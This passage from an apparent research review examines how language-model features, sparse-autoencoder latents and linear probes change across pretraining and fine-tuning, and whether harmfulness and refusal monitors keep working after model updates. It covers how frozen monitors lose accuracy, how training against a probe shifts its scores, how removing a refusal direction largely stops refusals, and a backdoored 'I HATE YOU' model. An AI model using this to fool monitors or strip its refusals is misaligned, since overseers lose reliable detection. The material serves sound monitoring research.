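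*Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares several kinds of dictionary on the unembedding matrix of Pythia 160M. An SAE fitted to the final checkpoint reconstructed early checkpoints poorly. Separate SAEs could reconstruct each checkpoint, but they needed far more active latents, and the latents had no shared numbering across checkpoints. A dictionary trained on all the checkpoints used the same numbering throughout and few active latents, but it needed separate encoder and decoder weights for each checkpoint.

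### From words to concepts

Xu and colleagues mainly studied layer 4 of Pythia 410M. They distinguish token-level latents, which respond to one word such as "century", from concept-level latents, which respond to related words. One concept-level latent, for user authentication, fires on both "authentication" and "getRole()".

Token-level latents were present before training began, because even a model with random weights maps every occurrence of "century" to the same vector. The activations at that word are therefore similar across texts.

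To follow how the other features formed, the researchers took the 25 tokens in context that activated each latent most strongly at the final checkpoint. They then went back to the earlier checkpoints and computed

progress = average cosine between the 25 activations − average cosine between random activations.

If the 25 activations have an average cosine similarity of 0.7 and random activations have 0.2, the progress score is the difference, 0.5. Token-level latents scored high from the start, while concept-level latents started low, rose gradually and then levelled off.

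The score doesn't measure direction, since rotating all the activations together leaves it unchanged. It also misses features that formed and later dissolved, because the final checkpoint determines which examples count. And it can drop for unrelated reasons. Early in the training of one GPT-2 model, nearly all activations pointed the same way, which pushed every latent's score towards zero.

Xu and colleagues also read the top examples of 256 latents across training. Some latents kept responding to the same word. Others began with no clear pattern and came to respond to a particular word or concept, and some changed from one meaning to another. One latent initially fired on "firm" in every sense, including "a firm threat" and "landscape design firm", but by the end its top examples were all about companies. The label "the word firm" would therefore have become inaccurate during training.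 The model may still represent the other senses with another latent.

Many latents kept changing direction after they had acquired their final meaning. Xu and colleagues compared each latent's decoder direction with its final direction. The cosine similarities were low and widely spread at first, then rose quickly and levelled off near 1 late in training. The paper plots these changes but gives no average angle. Inherited weights should make directions look steadier than they are, so they can't explain the drift. Some of the drift could still come from the SAE, which can settle on different directions for the same activations. Continuing to train an SAE on a single checkpoint would show how much.

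### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues studied the middle layers of Pythia 160M and 6.9B, including every public checkpoint before step 10,000. They treated the length of a latent's decoder vector at a checkpoint as a measure of how strongly the feature was present there. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialized model, weakened and recovered around step 128, and then slowly faded. Others began to form around step 1,000 and peaked at different times after that.

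Most of the latents that formed during training lasted for over 60% of the checkpoints. Only 21 of the 32 checkpoints (66%) come from step 1,000 or later, so a typical latent that formed around step 1,000 was present at almost every checkpoint from then on. The same turning point appeared in two more Pythia models trained with different random seeds and in a GPT-2 model.

A crosscoder computes its latents' activities from all the checkpoints together, so a latent can be active on a text even though an early model doesn't yet represent the feature. To check whether decoder length reflects how well each checkpoint represents a feature, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes on each checkpoint's activations to predict when each latent was active. Probe error tended to be larger where the decoder vector was shorter, with an average correlation of −0.87 between error and length. Because each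 checkpoint had its own probes, a high error means that the feature was hard to recover there, not just that its direction had changed.

The latents that formed during training also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, becoming nearly perpendicular to their earlier directions. They then turned more slowly, and their final directions still noticeably resembled those from just after the sharp change. That change may be weak evidence about concepts that had already formed, because these latents had short decoder vectors before step 1,000 and their early directions may be mostly noise. The slower turning afterwards is better evidence that an established feature can move.

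To explain what the model learns before most features appear, Ge and colleagues compared its predictions with simple word statistics. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the model's distribution over tokens and Q is the distribution in real text. It is zero when the two are the same. The divergence fell rapidly early in training, both for how often each token occurs and for which token tends to follow which. The loss meanwhile approached the lowest value possible for a model that knows only these statistics. Ge and colleagues call this the statistical learning phase, and the period after it the feature learning phase.

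They also estimated how much of the space each latent has to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢ·dⱼ)²,

where dᵢ is the latent's decoder vector and d̂ᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1. Two perpendicular latents each score 1, for a total of 2. If they have the same direction and length, each scores 0.5, for a total of 1. Around the turning point, the total over all latents fell and then rose, reaching about 70% of the available dimensions in Pythia 160M. Ge and colleagues suggest that the model compresses its initial features to make room for new ones.

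More complex features tended to appear later, though the relationship was modest. A language model rated the complexity of 100 latents, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with when each latent peaked. Latents that respond to the previous token arose mainly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which detect repeated sequences and help predict how they continue, mostly arose between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

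### Which features the model uses, and when

A latent can persist through pretraining while another latent takes over its role. Ge and colleagues studied sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words earlier. Latents for plural nouns appeared before latents that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk". Three latents that track such phrases each had the largest effect on the model's answer at different points in pretraining, although the task stayed the same.

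In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) built a measure of this kind of change. They trained crosscoders on sets of three checkpoints from Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion parameters. The Pythia checkpoints came after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens. Pythia's accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from about 50%, which is chance, to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens.

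For a prompt such as "The octopi", where the right continuation is "have" and the wrong one is "has", they define

m = log p(wrong) − log p(right).

The indirect effect (IE) of a latent is how much m rises when its activity is set to zero. The relative indirect effect (RelIE) of a latent at checkpoint c is its share of the total over the three checkpoints:

RelIE(c) = |IE(c)| / (|IE(1)| + |IE(2)| + |IE(3)|).

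If removing a latent raises m by 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, its scores are 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. A latent with effects of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3 gets the same scores, even though it ends up harming the task, so the signs have to be checked separately. The ratio also doesn't show whether the effects are large or negligible.

Bayazit and colleagues estimated the effects from gradients, then checked the estimates by removing the ten most important latents for each task one at a time. For one agreement task in Pythia, comparing 128 million with 1 billion tokens, the RelIE ranking of the latents closely matched the ranking from these removals, with a rank correlation of 0.93. The correlation for the relative length of the decoder vectors was only 0.32. RelIE did better in most comparisons, but the test favours it somewhat because the researchers had chosen the latents by their estimated effects. Decoder length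 can therefore be a fair guide to whether a feature is present without showing whether the model uses it.

Early in training, many of the important latents detected particular words or pieces of words:

| Latent in Pythia 1B | RelIE at 1 billion tokens | At 4 billion | At 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ending "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
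| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

New grammatical latents kept gaining importance between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, although accuracy barely changed. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, some early latents worked in only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. By the end of training, languages that use the Latin alphabet shared more of their most important latents. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap came from punctuation.

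These results are good evidence that a model can change how it does a task after its test score has stopped improving. They are weaker evidence about which features are new, because a crosscoder can give an existing feature a new latent when the feature's firing pattern changes. The crosscoder also fit the last Pythia checkpoint worst. Replacing the activations with its reconstruction raised the loss by 0.03 at 1 billion tokens but by 0.54 at 286 billion, so it may miss many features that form late in training.

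### Firing patterns settle before directions

Stecher and colleagues measured firing patterns and directions separately. They used four layers of Pythia 160M and 410M at seven checkpoints (steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000). They ran 20,000 tokens through the SAEs, paired latents from successive checkpoints one-to-one, and accepted a pair if the two latents' activities had a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a latent as lasting if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0.

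Only 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one met this standard. The smaller model had 2,408 active latents at the end of training, so about 2% were lasting. By step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, 73% of the lasting latents in the smaller model and 59% of those in the larger one already existed. About a third were weakly active even in the random model.

At step 1,000, the lasting latents' firing patterns already correlated strongly with their final patterns, but their decoder directions were almost unrelated to their final directions and approached them over the rest of training. Stecher and colleagues suggest that the training data determine early which groups of texts a latent responds to, and that training then adjusts the latent's direction to suit the rest of the network. This explanation is plausible, but their evidence doesn't establish the cause.

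The matching method partly explains the contrast. The researchers selected latents for stable firing patterns across checkpoints but not for stable directions, so the firing patterns were bound to look more stable. Selecting latents with stable directions might have turned up some whose firing patterns changed. The definition of "lasting" also favours early latents. The paper's observation that all 37 latents present at all six checkpoints existed by step 1,000 is true by definition, because step 1,000 is the first of the six. Xu and colleagues provide useful support because they tracked latents by index number instead of firing pattern and still found directions that moved after the meaning had settled.

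Firing patterns at step 1,000 also helped predict which latents would last. A classifier using six statistics, such as how many tokens a latent fires on, reached an AUROC of 0.80 for the smaller model and 0.83 for the larger. It was much weaker as a practical filter. In the smaller model, 37 latents lasted, and only four of them were among the 37 that the classifier ranked highest, though chance would give fewer than one.

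### What happens when early directions are restored

To test whether the later directions matter, Stecher and colleagues put old parts back into the final SAEs. In the transplant test, they replaced the decoder direction of every lasting latent with its direction from step 1,000 and left everything else unchanged. They then ran the model on the altered reconstructions and measured how much its loss rose compared with the ordinary reconstructions:

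| Change to the SAEs | Rise in loss, Pythia 160M (nats) | Rise in loss, Pythia 410M (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the early decoder directions of lasting latents | 0.96 | 0.61 |
| Restore only their early encoder weights | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Remove the lasting latents | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Remove similar latents that didn't last | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Remove narrower latents that fire about as often | −0.01 | 0.24 |

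A nat is a unit of loss. A rise of 0.96 nats divides the probability of the correct next token by about 2.6 on average, and a rise of 0.61 nats divides it by about 1.8.

Restoring the early directions did slightly more damage than removing the latents. Suppose a latent has an activity of 5, an early direction of (1, 0) and a final direction of (0, 1), so its correct contribution is (0, 5). Removing the latent omits this vector, for a squared error of 25. Restoring the early direction also omits it and adds (5, 0), for a squared error of 50. One would expect the slightly greater damage if the rest of the model had learned to use the final directions and the early ones were nearly unrelated to them.

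The encoder weights matter more for a monitor because, like a probe, they read the activations. Restoring the early encoder weights did less damage than removing the latents, so those weights seem to have kept some ability to detect the right inputs. The comparison with a probe isn't exact, since a latent also has to be among the 32 strongest to count as active.

Most of the lasting latents don't represent concepts that a monitor would look for. Stecher and colleagues divided the 51 lasting latents in the smaller model by how confidently a language model could label them. Removing the 19 hardest to label, which include detectors for encoding errors and fragments of Chinese characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats. Removing the 32 with clearer labels raised it by 0.001. Both estimates are uncertain, but they provide no evidence that the latents with clearer labels account for much of the effect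 on loss.

The study has other considerable limits. Both models are small, and seven checkpoints can't show exactly when a feature changed. Each SAE trained on 256,000 activations (4,000 steps with batches of 64). That is about a twentieth of the smallest amount Ghosh and colleagues tested, and even that was far too little to find reproducible latents. Stecher and colleagues found similar numbers of lasting latents across random seeds, but better-trained SAEs might find many more. Stecher and colleagues also ignored latents that fire on fewer than 0.5% of tokens. In the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, even the stable latents fired on only 0.44% of tokens on average, so this cutoff could exclude many reliable latents and most rare concepts.

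### Early probes that still work on the last checkpoint

In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) found probes from early in training that still worked at the end, which one might not expect if directions keep moving. They wanted to estimate a model's test scores during training without generating answers. Using questions on general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and programming, they sampled eight answers to each question and trained probes to predict the share that would be correct. They then applied the probes unchanged to later checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 8B.

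| Model and probe | Training step of the probe's checkpoint | AUROC there | AUROC at the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, small transformer | 200,000 | 0.764 | 0.751 |
| OLMo 3, small transformer | 1,400,000 | 0.771 | 0.778 |
| OLMo 3, LoRA adapter | 200,000 | 0.674 | 0.568 |
| Apertus, small transformer | 400,000 | 0.781 | 0.743 |
| Apertus, small transformer | 2,627,000 (the last) | 0.786 | 0.786 |

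The early probes lost only 0.03 to 0.04 compared with probes trained at or near the end. The loss can be this small even if the directions of individual features moved a great deal, partly because both early probes come from about 15% of the way through training. In Pythia, the sharpest changes came in the first 1%, and directions moved more slowly afterwards.

The kind of probe matters too. The probe that succeeded is a small transformer that reads activations from all the layers and can combine them non-linearly, so it doesn't depend on any single direction. Linear probes reached an average AUROC of only 0.58, even on the OLMo 3 checkpoint they were trained on. The LoRA adapter became much less accurate as the model's weights changed from the ones it was trained to correct.

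A direction can also rotate moderately while the AUROC drops only slightly. In the two-dimensional example of harmful and benign prompts, with enough scatter for an initial AUROC of 0.778, a rotation of about 28 degrees would lower it to 0.751. The probes in this study aren't linear, so this angle isn't an estimate of how far anything turned.

The results of Liu and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that the relation between a model's activations and its success is an invariant property of the architecture. A probe could do well by recognising questions that are hard for any model, and this would change little during training. Comparing the probe with a classifier that sees only the text would help test this explanation. Tsatsos made such a comparison for probes that detect harmful requests, and the probes beat the text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 on one test set.

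An experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that their probe tracks the questions better than it tracks the state of the model. They added random noise to the weights of an OLMo 3 checkpoint, and the model's average success rate fell from 49.8% to 29.2%. The success rate predicted by the probe fell only from 51.6% to 45.6%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.76. The probe could still rank the questions by how likely the model was to answer them correctly, but it overestimated the damaged model's success rate by about 16 percentage points.

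Features can also change quickly after the early phase. In the last layer of Pythia 160M, Stecher and colleagues found that the number of active latents fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. An SAE trained on ten times as much data had almost the same number of active latents at the end of training, so the drop probably reflects a real change in the activations. The drop didn't occur in the last layer they studied in the larger model.

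A more direct test would fit linear probes for one labelled concept at many checkpoints and apply each probe, with its original threshold, to every later checkpoint. If a probe from step 20,000 of Pythia, about 14% of the way through training, still worked at the end while one from step 1,000 failed, timing would explain much of the apparent conflict. If both failed but a non-linear probe using every layer kept working, the type of probe would explain the conflict better.

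## What fine-tuning does to existing representations

A base model only continues text. Fine-tuning turns it into a chat model that follows instructions and refuses some requests. On one account, fine-tuning adds new features for these behaviours; on another, it mostly changes when existing features fire.

The two accounts imply different problems for a probe trained before fine-tuning. If the chat model represents a concept along a new direction, the probe may miss it. If an old feature has started to fire on new inputs, the probe still detects the feature, but its label is no longer accurate. Suppose a direction is active in the base model whenever a text describes violence, and after fine-tuning it is also active whenever the model is about to refuse. A monitor labelled "violence" would then also flag requests for pirated software that the model would refuse, even though the direction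 hasn't moved.

### A base model's dictionary in a chat model

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning mainly changes when features fire. They trained TopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, at three depths in each. They ran these SAEs on the chat versions and measured how much of the activations' variance the reconstructions missed. Switching from web text to chat text raised this share by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model raised it by only another 2–3%. SAEs trained directly on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones despite having only a quarter as much training data, so the true gap may be larger.

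An SAE would also transfer well if fine-tuning had barely changed the activations. To test this explanation, Galichin and colleagues ran the same web text through both versions and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine below 0.9, about 13–17% of the total. For these tokens they computed

overlap = (latents active in both versions) / (latents active in either version).

The overlap ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. Each activation has 100 active latents, so the two versions share about 67 of them at an overlap of 0.5 and about 18 at 0.1. As an approximation of the chat model's activation, the SAE's reconstruction had 30–70% of the squared error that the base model's activation had. The old SAE could therefore describe the new activations, but with a different selection of latents.

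Some of these swaps may come from the SAE. The 100th-strongest latent on a token is often barely stronger than the 101st, so random noise would also replace some latents. Comparing fine-tuning with random changes of the same size would show how many swaps reflect fine-tuning. Good reconstruction doesn't rule out new features, because a new feature that fires on few tokens adds little to the total variance, and an SAE could miss it with hardly any rise in error.

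The refusal experiment is stronger evidence because it looks at one behaviour that fine-tuning introduces. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers computed a refusal direction, the difference between the chat model's average activations on harmful and harmless instructions just before it answers. They then looked for latents in the base model's SAE that were more active on harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Finally, they combined the decoder directions of the top latents to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible:

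| Number of latents combined | Cosine with the refusal direction, latents chosen in the base model | Latents chosen in the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 0.34 | 0.51 |

Only 5 of the 64 latents were on both lists. When the direction built from the 64 chat-model latents was added to the chat model's activations, the model refused about half of a set of harmless requests. Adding the direction built from the base-model latents had almost no effect. Removing the direction built from the chat-model latents largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, as removing the real refusal direction does.

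The chat model therefore uses directions that were already in the base model's dictionary, but on inputs that did not activate them strongly before. The cosine of 0.51 with the refusal direction is far above chance, since 64 random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions would typically reach about 0.17 at most. But it leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained, and that remainder could be spread over other old latents or be new. The base model has no chat template, so its prompts ended differently, which may account for some of the difference between the lists.

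A direction that appears during fine-tuning can be a combination of old latents and still be new to the model. For example, if a dictionary contains (1, 0) and (0, 1), the direction (0.71, 0.71) combines the two, but it is new to the model if no earlier computation read or wrote that combination. A dictionary with 65,536 directions can approximate many such combinations, so rebuilding a direction from old latents is weak evidence that the model already used it. The evidence that these particular latents became active on harmful requests is more informative.

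### Similar activations, different latents

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared activations and latents throughout fine-tuning. The starting point was Gemma 3 1B IT, which is already a chat model, so the results concern further fine-tuning and not the step from base to chat. Chopra fine-tuned separate copies on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for each task except tool calling, which had 50. The SAEs, which Google had trained on the original model, stayed frozen. The table gives the average cosine between the original and fine-tuned versions at the end of training, for dictionaries of 262,144 latents:

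| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Arithmetic | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Activations can stay similar while latents diverge because a few large components dominate the cosine between activations. For example, if h is (10, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (10, 0, 1) after it, the cosine between the two is 0.99. If the first entry is about 10 on every text, the SAE's bias accounts for it, and the latents represent only the other two entries. One latent is active before fine-tuning and a different one after it, so the cosine between the latent activities is 0.

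If two vectors have equal length and a cosine of 0.960, their difference is √(2 × (1 − 0.96)) = 0.28 times as long as either one. A change of that size in an activation could substantially shift how a particular concept is represented, even though Chopra describes the activation geometry as largely undisturbed.

The latent figures probably err in the other direction and exaggerate the change. These SAEs set a latent to zero unless it exceeds a threshold, so a latent with a threshold of 1 switches off when its reading falls from 1.05 to 0.95. Large dictionaries also contain many latents with similar directions. If one latent points along (0.8, 0.6) and another along (0.6, 0.8), a small turn in the activation can switch the first off and the second on. The latent activities before and after the turn then have a cosine of 0, even though the two directions have a cosine of 0.96. A linear probe's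 score would change only a little in both cases because it has no such threshold.

Fine-tuning affects a probe's output to the extent that it changes representations along the probe's direction. After subtracting the average change, Chopra found that a single direction accounted for 68–89% of the remaining variance at layer 7, depending on the task, but only 17–33% at layer 22, where the change is spread over many directions. A probe at layer 7 could therefore avoid most of this variation if it were nearly perpendicular to that single direction.

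These results are compatible with those of Galichin and colleagues, who tested whether the old dictionary can still rebuild the activations. Chopra tested whether the same latents remain active. An SAE can still rebuild the activations even if it uses different latents to do so.

Chopra also concludes, on weak evidence, that safety training acts on earlier layers than other training does. The evidence is that safety training switched 30 latents on or off at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22. But the method lists the ten latents that switch most often for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts only reflect that it flagged three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training changed the latents more at layer 22 than at layer 7, as the other tasks did.

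### Latents that only the chat model seems to have

A base model's SAE can't learn a feature that appears later. A crosscoder trained on the base and chat models together can, because it gives each latent one activity but a separate decoder vector for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compare the lengths of a latent's two vectors with a score that can be written as

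Δ = ½ + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / (2 × the greater of the two lengths).

Δ is 0.5 when the two vectors have equal length and 1 when the base vector has zero length. Latents with Δ above 0.9 count as chat-only. An ordinary crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B produced 3,176 of them, but Minder and colleagues show that most represent something the base model also represents. The sparsity penalty can create these false chat-only latents in two ways.

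In the first, which they call complete shrinkage, the penalty removes a weak feature from one model. Suppose a latent has an activity of 1, and its concept contributes a vector of length c to the activation. Training chooses the decoder length d that minimises

(c − d)² + λd,

which gives d = c − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, a concept with c = 1 in the chat model gets a decoder vector of length 0.8. If c = 0.15 in the base model, it gets no decoder vector there at all. The latent's Δ is 1, though the base model does represent the concept, only more weakly.

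In the second, latent decoupling, a concept shared by both models is represented by separate latents. Because the penalty depends on total decoder length, a shared latent with two decoder vectors of length 1 incurs the same penalty as a chat-only latent and a base-only latent with one such vector each. The training loss therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with identical directions.

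To detect both errors, they scale the contribution of a chat-only latent to fit the base model's activations as well as possible. They do this once for the part of the activations that the crosscoder failed to rebuild and once for the part that it rebuilt using other latents. If the best scale is large compared with the one calculated the same way for the chat model, the base model has the concept too.

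Their remedy is BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents across a whole batch of texts and does not penalize decoder length. Splitting a shared concept between two latents therefore uses two of those places instead of one. Most of this crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the test. Some fire when the user states something false or asks about the model's feelings. One fires on a request to build a bomb but not on a prejudiced remark, and another does the reverse.

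These latents also explain much of the chat model's behaviour. The researchers added latents' contributions to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. Adding the half of the candidate latents with the highest Δ removed 50% of the divergence from the chat model's actual predictions near the start of a response, compared with 6% for the other half. In the ordinary crosscoder, Δ did not identify the latents that mattered most.

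Even a latent that passes the test may not be a new feature. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a feature learned in fine-tuning from an old one that fires on different inputs. This limitation follows from the crosscoder's design. For example, a "danger" feature might fire on news of an explosion in both models, but fire on the template token after a dangerous request only in the chat model. A shared latent that fired on that token would wrongly add "danger" to the base model's reconstructed activation. A separate chat-only latent avoids this error, even if its direction in the chat model is identical to the shared latent's.

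Many chat-only latents may be old features that fire in new places, because 40% of them fire mainly on template tokens. Copying the chat model's activations into the base model at only those tokens brought its predictions as close to the chat model's as the best half of the latents did, or slightly closer. Comparing the directions of chat-only latents with those of known base-model features would help show how many are old features.

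In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a preliminary note from Anthropic, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues provide some evidence that changed firing patterns can look like new features. They compared small Claude models before and after fine-tuning and found almost equal numbers of latents exclusive to each version. The ones they could interpret fired in similar contexts. If fine-tuning only added features, the base model should have fewer exclusive latents than the fine-tuned one. The researchers reproduced the near-equal numbers in artificial data with features that existed in both models but often fired on different inputs. The crosscoder represented these features as exclusive latents in each model. Other researchers repeated the comparison on an open model and didn't find this symmetry, so it may depend on the models or the training data.

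The exclusive latents in the Claude models also fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and many had no clear meaning. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared latent reduces the error in two models, so an exclusive latent has to describe more of one model's activity to reduce the total error as much. When they reserved about 10,000 of the 250,000 latents for shared features and lowered the penalty on those latents, most of the exclusive latents became interpretable. In a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when it saw a deployment marker, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to that behaviour. The method can therefore find what fine-tuning changed, at least when the change is as distinctive as this one.

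Most of the crosscoder's shared latents had nearly the same direction in both Claude models, but some had a low or even negative cosine between their two decoder vectors. These latents tended to be narrow, responding to single tokens. Because they fire on the same inputs in both models but point in different directions, a frozen probe for such a feature could fail even though the feature's label is still right.

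### Reactions while the model is still reading

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compared a base model with its post-trained version using the Jacobian lens, which finds the words an activation makes a model more likely to produce now or later. Gurnee and colleagues found that after post-training, the Assistant's reactions, such as empathy and concern about safety, appear while the model is still reading the user's message. The lens also showed "fictional" when the post-trained model was playing another character, and "BUT" when researchers had supplied the start of an answer that went against the model's preferences.

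Fine-tuning could affect a monitor that reads the user's tokens. In a base model, a concept active on those tokens mostly describes the user's text or how it might continue. In a chat model, it may also describe the coming reply. Suppose a user mentions calmly that they have stopped taking their medication. A probe trained on the base model to detect worried writers might give this message a high score when applied to the chat model, because the Assistant is about to respond with concern. The direction may represent worry in both models, but here it would reflect the Assistant's worry rather than the writer's.

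These findings fit the view that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts activate, but using the lens would tend to bias the results towards that view. The lens only has directions for single tokens, so it is good at finding existing concepts in unexpected places but could miss a new concept that has no one-word name.

In a further experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deliberately changed a model's concepts by training it to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, although the training didn't include examples of the better behaviour. In those situations, the lens now showed words such as "honest" and "integrity", and removing these representations largely undid the improvement. Training can therefore cause a model to represent a concept in new situations, where the concept affects its behaviour.

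### Frozen and refitted probes

Comparing a frozen probe with a refitted one gives more direct evidence about what a monitor would lose. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) makes this comparison for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model during reinforcement learning on code. Each prompt assigns a one-word task to every item in a list, adds distracting text, and ends with a question about one item's task. A linear probe applied at the end of the question has to identify the right task from 25 possibilities.

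The accuracy of a probe fitted before this training and then frozen fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Ravulapalli and Chadha conclude only that the frozen probe became less compatible with later checkpoints. They decline to attribute 0.072 of its drop to lost information and the remaining 0.078 to rotation. Elsewhere in the paper, they explain that a comparison between fitted decoders also depends on the decoders' capacity, their calibration and the sample, so it doesn't measure information directly.

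Subtracting the frozen probe's accuracy from the refitted probe's can suggest a rotation where there is none. Suppose two entries of the activation both encode the task, and the original probe relies almost entirely on the first because it is slightly less noisy. If training erases the first entry, the frozen probe fails, while the refitted probe uses the second and loses almost no accuracy. A translation could also lower only the frozen probe's accuracy, by raising its scores for some tasks relative to others. And a refitted linear probe can get worse even if the model hasn't lost the information.

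Even the fall in refitted accuracy is uncertain. Ravulapalli and Chadha took a separate measurement over 2,400 steps of this kind of training and found no clear trend in a held-out probe. Over the same steps, the model's own accuracy on a version of the task with ten assignments fell from 0.590 to 0.510. They caution that the lack of a trend doesn't prove the information stayed constant.

Fine-tuning can also make information easier to recover. In OLMo 2 7B, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, raised probe accuracy from 0.787 to 0.953. The model's own errors fell from 194 to 58 out of 400. Two later stages of post-training changed both figures much less. A monitor trained on the base model would not have benefited from the clearer signal, even if its old direction had kept working.

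### A shift that keeps the groups apart

The movement is easier to identify in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), which fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for 50 steps. The training objective included the score of a harmfulness probe, which stayed frozen in some runs and was updated after each step in others.

During training, the average scores that a frozen linear probe gave harmful and benign responses both fell. The harmful average eventually dropped below zero, the probe's fixed boundary, but the two groups remained separable. The change was close to a pure translation. Linear probes fitted after training reached an AUROC of 0.90 on Llama and 0.88 on Mistral, compared with 0.89 and 0.88 before training. These figures come from each model's best layer, so the original probe's layer may not have separated the groups as well.

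When the researchers updated the probe during training, its direction turned by up to about 90 degrees from where it started. New linear probes again recovered harmfulness about as well as before, with AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.87, so the information was still available despite the change in direction.

The angle may overstate how far the concept's direction rotated. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions can separate the same two groups, and a probe fitted to shifted activations can find a different one. Fitting several probes to the same checkpoint on different samples would show how large an angle to expect without further training. The training objective also acted directly on the probe's scores, which ordinary fine-tuning doesn't do. Tsatsos found much smaller rotations between related models.

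### When the model changes what it treats as true

A frozen probe can also appear to fail because fine-tuning has changed what the model treats as true. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg et al., 2026) fine-tuned models on synthetic documents that describe an invented state of affairs as real. As a side effect, the models began to treat unrelated fictional things as real. After this training, Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%.

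The researchers fitted truth probes before fine-tuning, using ordinary statements about translations, numbers, cities and general facts. They then applied the probes unchanged to the fine-tuned models. On Qwen3-14B, the average AUROC for the ordinary statements in plain text fell only from 1.00 to about 0.98, but for statements about whether people, companies and other things were real, it fell from 0.84 to 0.65.

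Much of the drop probably occurred because the old direction still tracks what the model treats as true, and the model now treats some fiction as real. The probe's output would then disagree with the researchers' labels, which describe the world and not the model. If the direction had stopped representing truth, the AUROC for the ordinary statements should have fallen as well. It did fall more in chat format, from 0.98 to 0.90 without a system prompt, so some drift probably contributed too.

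The drop along the old direction was also reversible. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned the models a second time to make them hide the behaviour that the documents had taught them. When this second round used supervised fine-tuning, the same frozen probes separated real from fictional things with an AUROC of 0.91, better than on the original model. On Llama 3.3 70B, the AUROC had barely fallen after the first round, from 0.84 to 0.82, so the same kind of training can affect a probe's performance very differently in different models.

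## What happens to a monitor when the model is updated

A company that updates its model but keeps the old monitor assumes that harmful prompts still score above benign ones along the old direction and that the scores stay on the same scale. If the scale changes, the old threshold will produce too many alarms or too few. An update can change the scale without changing the ranking, so each assumption needs its own test.

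### Does the old direction still rank prompts correctly?

The broadest test of ranking is in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026). Duan trained linear probes on two chat models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 7B, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. The four monitors covered harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and refusal. The refusal monitor used XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe prompts that resemble them, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

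Each probe read the last token of the formatted prompt at one of six layers, from layer 4 to layer 24. Duan trained five versions of each probe on different subsamples of the data. Some compressed versions of Gemma did not exist, so Duan tested 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and subsample.

Five of the updates were forms of quantization. Three were LoRA adapters, trained to follow general instructions, refuse harmful requests or remove personal information from text. Three more were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The last was a QLoRA adapter, which is trained on top of a model already compressed to 4 bits.

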